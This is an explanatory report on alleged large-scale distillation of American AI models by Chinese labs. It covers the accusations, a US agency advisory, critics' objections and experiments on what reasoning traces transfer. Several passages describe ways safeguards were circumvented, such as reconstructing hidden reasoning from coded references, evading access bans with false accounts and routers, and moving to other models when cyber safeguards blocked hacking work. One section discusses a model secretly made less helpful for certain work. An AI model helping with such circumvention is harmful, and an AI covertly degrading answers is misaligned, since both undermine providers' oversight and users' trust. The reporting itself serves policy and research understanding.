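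According to the allegations, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of those answers for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

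This makes the counts harder to interpret, because an answer sent to a customer is not necessarily training data. It also gives Anthropic unusually specific evidence, since the relayed requests included internal plans from a Chinese technology company and working passwords for a Russian government database. Those customers could confirm that they had sent this material to DeepSeek, if they were willing.

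Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way around one of Anthropic's protections. Claude's API replaces the raw reasoning trace with a coded reference, which customers send back in later requests so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. The two labs allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full trace.

Zhipu's campaign bears most directly on the safety argument. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company wrote hacking challenges and collected solutions from the best model of another American lab, which Anthropic doesn't name. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose the other two models specifically because they considered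 their safeguards weaker. If that is right, at least one distiller deliberately sought dangerous skills, and Fable's safeguards pushed the campaign to other models without ending it.

Xiaomi allegedly replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude to produce better training examples. Anthropic gives no counts for the other two labs. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a proxy reseller through a shell company. The evidence about MiniMax's motive is circumstantial. Anthropic infers that the reseller is meant to collect training data because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

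### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

OpenAI and Google made their own complaints on the same day in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that, according to OpenAI, people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways to get round its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. This was firmer than OpenAI's statement in January 2025, which said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. The activity OpenAI described is evidence of attempts to gain access, but it doesn't show what went into any particular DeepSeek model.

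OpenAI objects to copies that compete with its models, however they are made. In a passage quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, it recognised legitimate uses of distillation but ruled out using its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models".

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Google concluded from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The company says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

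Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies around the world, but didn't name any company. It had observed no direct attacks on its frontier models by government-backed hacking groups. Its account supports the claim that copying is common, but not that only Chinese companies do it.

### The agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). StepFun was not among the labs Anthropic had accused. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They recommend defences, including changing the answers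 that suspected distillers receive.

Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of text a company collects shows how much it wanted the data, and doesn't establish how much of its model's ability came from that data.

The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied has a more basic problem. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The developers' public release dates don't fit:

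| Date | Models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | Updated V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
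| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Of the models the agencies list, the original R1 could have learned only from those that already existed when it was trained. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, as was GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". The list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled.

Later versions explain part of the list. The R1 update of May 2025 could have used Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, but it came out months before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which left time only for some late fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so among these releases only the final V3.2 could plausibly have been trained on its outputs. The list therefore makes sense if "V3" means every version up to December 2025, but then the agencies' dates are wrong, since Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025.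 The agencies may have combined observations from a longer period under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models.

These errors don't clear DeepSeek, which could have copied GPT-4o in late 2024. That would fit the suspicious traffic that Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw that autumn. But most of the list is irrelevant to the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025.

The entries for Moonshot raise other doubts. One of the models it supposedly distilled is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Five weeks might be enough for late fine-tuning, especially if Moonshot could switch models as quickly as MiniMax did. But Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable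 or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have other evidence, but they have not published it.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic can count requests in its own records, but it has to infer whether someone meant to train a model on the answers and which company was responsible. For the February campaigns, it relied on internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It expressed "high confidence" in its attributions then and again in September.

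Outsiders cannot verify most of this. In the September report, Anthropic published internet domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, so that other companies could look for the same operators. It published nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns, though it says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Caution is reasonable here because a public list would help distillers avoid detection.

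The labs' and agencies' accounts agree on several points. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe DeepSeek using intermediaries to hide its requests, and five of the six companies the agencies name also appear in Anthropic's reports. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the sources were clearly independent, but the agencies may have relied on information from the labs. The labs also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for export controls. Even so, Chinese labs very likely collected Claude's answers on a large scale through false accounts. Showing that those answers made a particular model much better is harder without access to the accused company's training data.

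### The replies from China

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's February accusations (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Two days after the agencies' advisory, Stan (2026) knew of no public rebuttal from any of the six companies (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). DeepSeek's most specific denial remains its earlier statement to R1's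 referees that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI.

The Chinese government has said more. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance but did not address the allegations against each company. The Commerce Ministry had already replied to American accusations about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

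After the US cybersecurity advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce again said the charges had no factual or legal basis. It also repeated its accusation of double standards, arguing that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

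The comparison leaves out how the companies got access. A lab doesn't need thousands of false accounts to distil a model that its developer has published for others to use, and the ministry did not respond to the evidence about those accounts. Its complaint about the terms of service is more substantial. It says that American companies abuse their market position by imposing broad geographic restrictions, and that the security agencies are now defending those terms. Even if every campaign happened as Anthropic describes, governments would still have to decide how far a company that sells answers should be able to control who buys them and how buyers use them.

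## The case that the threat is overstated and the remedies do harm

The labs' campaign against distillation has drawn two objections. Some researchers and investors consider distillation ordinary work and think it explains only part of China's progress. Others accept that copying is a real problem but think the labs' secrecy and hidden restrictions do too much harm to honest users.

### Ordinary work with synthetic data

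Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build Olmo, a family of models from the American research institute Ai2, which publishes the models' weights, training data and code. In his response to Anthropic's February accusations, he called synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving a model day to day. Most of this work is harmless. A team pays to run a strong model on a lot of existing text and gets a small amount of good training material.

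Lambert also sees distillation as a way to rent computing power. A research cluster is a large financial commitment, while an API charges only for what a customer uses. Olmo's developers couldn't afford the hardware to make synthetic data for one model, so they used millions of processor hours on a supercomputer and cloud credits from a research programme. Chinese labs have a similar motive. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

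It can be hard to say whether a model is distilled. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert gives the example of a team that uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text. The team then converts a large collection of documents with the tool and trains a new language model on them. GPT contributed to that model, but only through the tool.

Lambert says that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mixture of open and closed ones. He thinks most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled something from Claude, GPT or Gemini. Before the Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts for distillation. The Nvidia example is the weakest evidence of questionable practice, since the company used models that their developers had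 published for others to build on. The other examples suggest that American developers often work in the grey area of providers' terms.

Critics who think the threat is overstated also doubt that Chinese labs depend on distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that losing access to American models would not slow them much. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. According to Beren, labs use another model's answers mainly to get their own model started on a new kind of problem, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the starting examples, but labs distil because it is faster and cheaper.

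Even people who consider distillation important list other causes of Chinese labs' progress. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credits these labs with world-class researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models. It thinks distillation helps them with the expensive final step from a good base model to one near the frontier.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers at the Chinese company behind TikTok from distilling rivals' models (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the companies Anthropic has accused of distillation. If the report is right, at least one large Chinese developer thought it could do without distillation. But Zhang also accepted that progress would be slower, which suggests that distillation does speed up development.

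### xAI's use of OpenAI's models

The best-known American example came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found and now accuses of betraying its nonprofit mission. On April 30, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and when the lawyer pressed him for a yes or no, he said "partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

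Musk had a reason to describe the practice as normal, and it's unclear from "partly" how much xAI copied, or how. TechRound, citing Reuters, reports that he also said it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Checking a model's answers against another model's is different from training on the other model's answers, although a lab can also use the results as grades in reinforcement learning.

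Musk admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, while the Chinese companies' accusers rely on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check. xAI's Grok is one of the four model families that the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies copied. If both accounts are right, some of what the Chinese companies took from Grok may have originally come from OpenAI.

### Books, web pages and false accounts

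Many people find the complaint hypocritical because the labs trained their own models on other people's work. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) also mentions a separate case over scraping Reddit and describes the reaction to the February accusations as notably sceptical.

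In remarks collected in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, argues that companies which never asked permission to train on human knowledge shouldn't dictate what customers do with the answers they buy. He wants smaller American labs to be free to distil frontier models openly, as paying customers. He doesn't defend the use of stolen credentials. Y Combinator invests in start-ups that would presumably benefit from cheaper models, so Tan has an interest in the outcome.

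The labs reply that the Chinese companies' methods were different from their own. American developers defend their data collection as fair use, a rule in copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic complains that companies used fraudulent accounts and evaded a ban on access from China, which a developer doesn't need to do to read a public web page. The labs also point to scale. A student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers is no threat to the provider, but Lambert estimates that the two largest campaigns of February may have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens.

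The point about fraud is a good defence of labs that trained on public pages, but a weaker one for a company accused of using pirated books. The Chinese campaigns were much larger than academic work, but the labs' own collection of text was also enormous. Neither point addresses Tan's request for permission to distil without fraud. Even if the labs are hypocrites, the copying could still do the damage they describe.

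Lambert accepts much of the complaint about fraud but objects to the name "distillation attack". He would call the false accounts and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning "jailbreaking or abuse", so that nobody confuses them with distillation, a standard research method. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically foolish, also objects to the name. It argues that Anthropic has put breach of contract, fraud and the secret forwarding of customers' requests under one label so that American lawmakers will ban training on a model's outputs altogether. It also criticizes the Chinese founders for failing to foresee that a commercial dispute could become a matter of national security.

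The choice of name matters in law because a rule against distillation, unlike one against false accounts, might stop an academic from training on answers obtained honestly. In July 2026 a group of companies asked American policymakers to respect this difference. Their open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a widely used technique and asks for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, including OpenAI and Google. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The accusation is consistent with the letter if OpenAI objects to how Moonshot got the answers, but OpenAI's February memo also ruled out using its outputs to build imitations of its models.

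### The charge of lobbying

*6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) calls the debate "largely a regulatory capture campaign", meaning an effort by companies to shape rules to suit themselves. Anthropic publishes its accusations with policy recommendations and, in Lambert's view, very little technical evidence. It would also gain a lot if the government banned the models of the companies it accuses. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 David Sacks, one of DeepSeek's accusers in 2025, was among those warning that scrutiny of open-weight models could lead to regulatory capture.

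Anthropic has also used the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Lambert wrote in February that stopping distillation seemed almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. He objects instead to remedies that would take Chinese open-weight models away from American users.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge in July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but argued that it would do little for safety because the people most likely to misuse a model are not law-abiding American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In his view, distillation can bring Chinese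 labs to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot put China ahead.

This answers the claim that Anthropic is openly seeking a ban, but Lambert's worry remains because a crackdown could have much the same effect. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign organisation. American companies might stop using a sanctioned developer's models out of caution, even if no law forbade it.

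Lambert also argues that if Anthropic's models are as powerful as the company says, it should be able to secure its own API. This argument is less convincing, because skill at programming or hacking doesn't enable a model to predict what a customer will do with an answer.

The investor and writer Kevin Xu, whom Lambert quotes, suggests that a crackdown could backfire. As long as Chinese labs rely on answers from American models, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would extend the American lead for a while but might produce stronger competitors later. Xu's argument works only if distillation has kept Chinese labs from doing their own research, but Beren's description of their reinforcement learning suggests they already do plenty of research.

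### What hidden defences cost honest users

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted on an AI forum in June, takes copying by competitors seriously but criticises one of Anthropic's responses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it secretly made the model less helpful with requests it classed as frontier AI development. After protests, it made the restriction visible within days. The restriction was separate from Fable's protection against distillation, which Anthropic already told users about when it was active. But the two had related purposes, because Anthropic meant the restriction to stop competitors from using the model to build their own.

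The essay's main objection to hidden safeguards is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. When a visible safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user complains and the company can correct its classifier. A hidden one produces no complaints, so the company has less reason to improve it. The company could also widen the safeguard's scope without anyone outside noticing, because users who saw worse answers couldn't tell a new restriction from an ordinary decline in quality.

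The restriction was especially likely to affect safety researchers because much of their work, such as training models to behave better and studying their inner workings, resembles the development of a new model. The essay's author asked friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether the restriction would affect them, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. This is anecdotal evidence from the first day after the release, but it suggests that the restriction could harm researchers even when it didn't affect their requests. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who can't tell whether a bad answer is deliberate has reason to distrust every answer.

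The essay fairly sets out an argument for secrecy. People who try to get past a safeguard often send many versions of a request and learn from each refusal, and they have much less to learn from if the model just gives a slightly worse answer. But the author wonders why Anthropic didn't then hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a breach would presumably matter more.

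Anthropic defended technical limits as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". If written terms are the only protection, companies that ignore them can use Claude to build a competing model and gain an advantage over companies that obey. This is a strong argument for some technical barrier, but a weaker one for hiding the barrier from honest users. Anthropic's quick reversal suggests that it could manage without hiding it.

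Technical barriers can also hinder rule-followers the most. A company with thousands of false accounts can try another account or another lab's model, as Zhipu allegedly did when Fable's cyber safeguards got in its way. A university group doesn't have those accounts and isn't willing to lie about who it is. According to Sequoia, American developers can't lawfully distil from the best American models, so they build on Chinese open-weight models that may contain what Chinese labs extracted from American ones.

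Outside researchers have already lost access to reasoning traces that some of them studied, and losing Chinese models would hurt them more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing them would be a "big problem for doing research", since scientists can modify and examine open-weight models in ways that closed ones don't allow. Lambert estimates that American replacements with a real community of users would take more than six months to build. He thinks many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects by then.

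### Who ends up with the power

The forum essay also objects that a few people at one company decided overnight which kinds of AI research the public could do with its best model. If such models speed up AI research, a lab that withholds this help from others also becomes harder to catch. The author calls this "pulling up of the ladder". Tan describes a similar nightmare, in which a single company with the best researchers and the most capital runs so far ahead that nobody can compete.

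The July letter also argues that depending on a few closed models is unsafe for society, because each is a single point of failure and outsiders can't see its faults. Many signatories have commercial reasons to want open models. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, both of which become more valuable when models are cheap.

Amodei agrees that open weights can strengthen competition, but he worries more that an authoritarian government could use a superior model to gain lasting military dominance or repress its own people, whether or not it published the weights. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders, because an attacker with a capable model might create a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides worry about concentrated power, and they disagree partly because Amodei expects it in a state and the other side expects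 it in a company.

Lambert suggests that a lab with a truly dangerous model should not offer it through an API. That would protect the model better than any filter, but it would also deny outside researchers and small companies all access, the outcome critics of secrecy most want to avoid.

### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far to trust a company or a government. Others depend on facts that researchers can investigate:

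- How much ability do a model's answers carry? Amodei thinks they bring Chinese labs within months of the frontier. Lambert and Beren think the contribution is real but smaller, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that it shrinks as reinforcement learning grows. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3, contrary to the American agencies' advisory. Critics of secrecy can accept either estimate, but the less a copy gains, the harder it is to justify restrictions on everyone else.
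- What do secrecy and monitoring cost? Anthropic measured its hidden restriction by the share of traffic it touched. The forum essay's author counts lost trust and abandoned research as well, which are much harder to measure. Lambert worries most about researchers and small companies losing open models.
- Does a copy lose the original's safety? The labs say it probably does. Lambert answers that closed models are less safe than they look, because people keep getting past their protections, and a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic was sharing it with very few organisations. If safety training survives copying, or if developers can restore it cheaply, the case for guarding outputs becomes mainly commercial.
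- Can the law do the work instead? Amodei and the July letter's signatories both favour targeted legal measures. Lambert expects Chinese companies to ignore them, as he says Chinese developers of image and video models have done with copyright, and would leave enforcement to the labs. The critics of secrecy have the most to gain from a law that works, since a lab that could sue or otherwise punish a distiller would have less reason to restrict its other customers.

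## How much ability passes through the outputs

Early experiments in 2023 suggested that a student model learns little more than its teacher's style. But by 2025, researchers could greatly improve a model's mathematical reasoning with a thousand examples from a stronger one.

### From style to reasoning

Two months after Stanford released Alpaca, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

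The students did much worse on standard tests. On factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The students' confident, well-organised answers had impressed the raters, who missed many of the errors. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more conversations made little difference.

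The researchers also tried copying a single skill. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the factual test. After training on those, the same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% on the test, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. So even in 2023, a distiller could copy a narrow skill fairly well, but not general ability.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues set out to copy reasoning from one model to another. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They picked 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

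| Test | Qwen before training | s1 | OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 84.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.0% | 59.6% | 73.3% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was from 8 correct answers to 17. Two of the extra nine came from a technique unrelated to Gemini. When the model was about to stop thinking, the researchers added the word "Wait" so that it would keep going and check its work. They also found that choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. A model trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more competition problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000, while a model trained on 1,000 random examples solved four fewer.

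The better starting model explains much of the change since 2023. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 1 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Qwen could already solve 84% of the MATH-500 problems before it was trained on Gemini's reasoning. It still needed to learn to reason at length and check its work, which a thousand demonstrations could apparently teach. The teacher's text was different too, since Gemini showed its reasoning when the demonstrations were collected, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 gave only finished answers.

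The science scores suggest that the older finding still holds for knowledge. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on factual knowledge, s1 remained almost 14 points behind o1-preview. A thousand traces can train a student model to use knowledge it already has, but they contain very little information about subjects such as chemistry.

### What reasoning adds for different students

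A weaker student may not be able to follow the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B on traces from three commercial models and compared the results with those from training on questions and final answers alone.

| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
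| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The large gain on school mathematics probably overstates how much ability was transferred, because the starting score is suspiciously low. Meta reported 77.7% on that test for its own fine-tuned version of the same model. Before training on the traces, the model could probably do much of the arithmetic but failed because it didn't set out its answers as the test required. If so, the traces mainly taught it how to lay out a solution. On the harder problems, Claude's traces raised the student's score about five points above what it reached by training on final answers, and Gemini's raised it by less than one.

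A similar doubt affects Jiang's finding that removing the teacher's reasoning cut a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Jiang deliberately used a student that was already capable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for which Alibaba had reported a score of about 75% on a larger version of the same test. Although the test conditions may have differed, training on bare answers seems to have damaged the student's existing ability by teaching it to skip its working. The experiment shows that bare answers make poor training data for mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that the full answers taught the student anything new.

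Training on a teacher's reasoning also helps with practical tasks, though the teacher's actions alone are useful. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of them when the training data included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when it included only the teacher's actions. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 250 characters lowered the score to 26.8%, worse than leaving the reasoning out, perhaps because the student learned to break off mid-thought. Giving the teacher more room to think also lowered the student's score, to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that the teacher then did more of its thinking internally and wrote down only a summary.

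A distiller may also not need the teacher's exact words. *TraceForge* (2026) used a separate model to write reasoning in the style of Alibaba's Qwen, the student's model family. In two comparisons using the same questions and answers, students trained on this reasoning scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's own traces. A company that can see only a model's answers might therefore have its own model write plausible reasoning for each one.

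### Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8

Anthropic tested how much a strong student model gains from training on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning rather than on summaries of it. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work, and the journalist 许 reported the scores in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The student was a pretrained Claude model, which had learned from a large body of text but had not yet gone through the later training that turns such a model into a product. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, the version trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and the version trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

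The gap of 8.6 points is 43 of the 500 problems, and it means the student with full reasoning failed on 30% fewer problems. Chance in which problems the test includes would typically produce a difference of two or three points, so the effect is probably real. Jiang found no such effect in programming, but that test asked for single short functions. SWE-bench problems require a model to search through a large program for the cause of a fault, and a finished correction leaves out most of that search.

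The experiment lacks a version of the student that trained without any Opus data, so nobody can tell how much the summaries taught it. Suppose that such a version would have scored *b*. The summaries then provided this share of the total benefit from Opus's reasoning:

$$\text{share} = \frac{71.8 - b}{80.4 - b}$$

| Score without Opus data, *b* | Gain from summaries | Gain from full reasoning | Share from summaries |
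|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8 points | 40.4 points | 79% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 58% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 17% |

A distiller who gets only summaries still gains most of the ability that can be distilled from Opus if *b* is 40%, but almost none if *b* is 70%, in which case the hidden reasoning matters a great deal. The 8.6-point gap is the same in every row.

The choice of student also limits how far the result applies to rivals. Anthropic's pretrained model probably learned from much of the same text as Opus, so Opus's reasoning may have suited it unusually well. A Chinese lab would start with its own model, which might learn less easily from Opus's reasoning but might also have more room to improve. Repeating the experiment with a student from another company's model family would show which effect is larger.

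Anthropic's result shows that full reasoning gives a capable student useful information about programming that a summary leaves out. OpenAI appears to have reached a similar view about hacking skills, since its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has a section on why exact reasoning traces need protection for cyber safety.

### How much text the campaigns collected

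Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens covers the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax that Anthropic reported in February 2026, which made about 16 million exchanges between them. Interconnects assumes that each one ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens:

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 160 \text{ billion}$$

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 25{,}000 = 400 \text{ billion}$$

Lambert rounds the lower figure to 150 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for Ai2's Olmo 3 came to 20 billion, so the two campaigns could have produced 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, and that increasing Olmo's data tenfold would have been reasonable.

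The total number of tokens is proportional to the average length of an exchange, which is a guess. The reasoning examples DeepSeek made with R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens, and at that length the campaigns would have yielded 86 billion tokens. Coding agents make the total harder to estimate because they usually resend the whole conversation at each step, so a long exchange may contain little new text from Claude.

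The volume of outputs is also a poor guide to how much a student model gains, because the gain depends on what the student can already do. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That was 150 times as many examples as s1 used, yet Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he expected them to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. Qwen2.5, the base model for s1, had never learned to reason at length, so a few demonstrations helped it a lot. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so to benefit it would have needed outputs it couldn't easily produce itself.

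The numbers Anthropic published in September are much larger. At the same lengths, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is far more than a lab would normally use for fine-tuning, and enough to contribute to earlier stages of training. This is an upper range for the useful data, because a lab would discard wrong, repetitive and badly written answers before training.

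### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

However much text a distiller collects, it can't simply feed that text into reinforcement learning, which now produces a large part of a leading model's ability. The method improves the average reward *J* by adjusting the model in this direction:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[A(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\right]$$

Here *y* is an attempt at a problem, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the student would write it, and *A*(*y*) is its advantage over the other attempts in its group. The formula averages over attempts drawn from *p*, so it raises or lowers the probability of attempts the student actually makes.

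A distiller could in principle train on the teacher's attempts instead of the student's own and correct for the difference by weighting each attempt by *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), where *p* is the student's probability of producing it and *q* is the teacher's. But the API usually hides *q*. Even with *q*, the correction would fail on long answers, because the ratio is a product over every token. If the student gives each token a probability just 1% lower than the teacher did, the ratio after 5,000 tokens is 0.99 to the power of 5,000, or about 10⁻²², so the attempt would have almost no influence on the training.

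To finish most long tasks, a student must also notice its mistakes and recover from them. If it makes a mistake at 1% of steps, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. A strong teacher rarely makes the same mistakes, so its transcripts contain few examples of recovering from them, and the student has to generate those examples itself. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) described the field as moving from static imitation towards models that learn by interacting with their surroundings.

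*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of training can add. Cognition, an American company that makes coding agents, took Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and gave it more. The model's score rose from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own test of whether code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, and from 72.7% to 81.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line.

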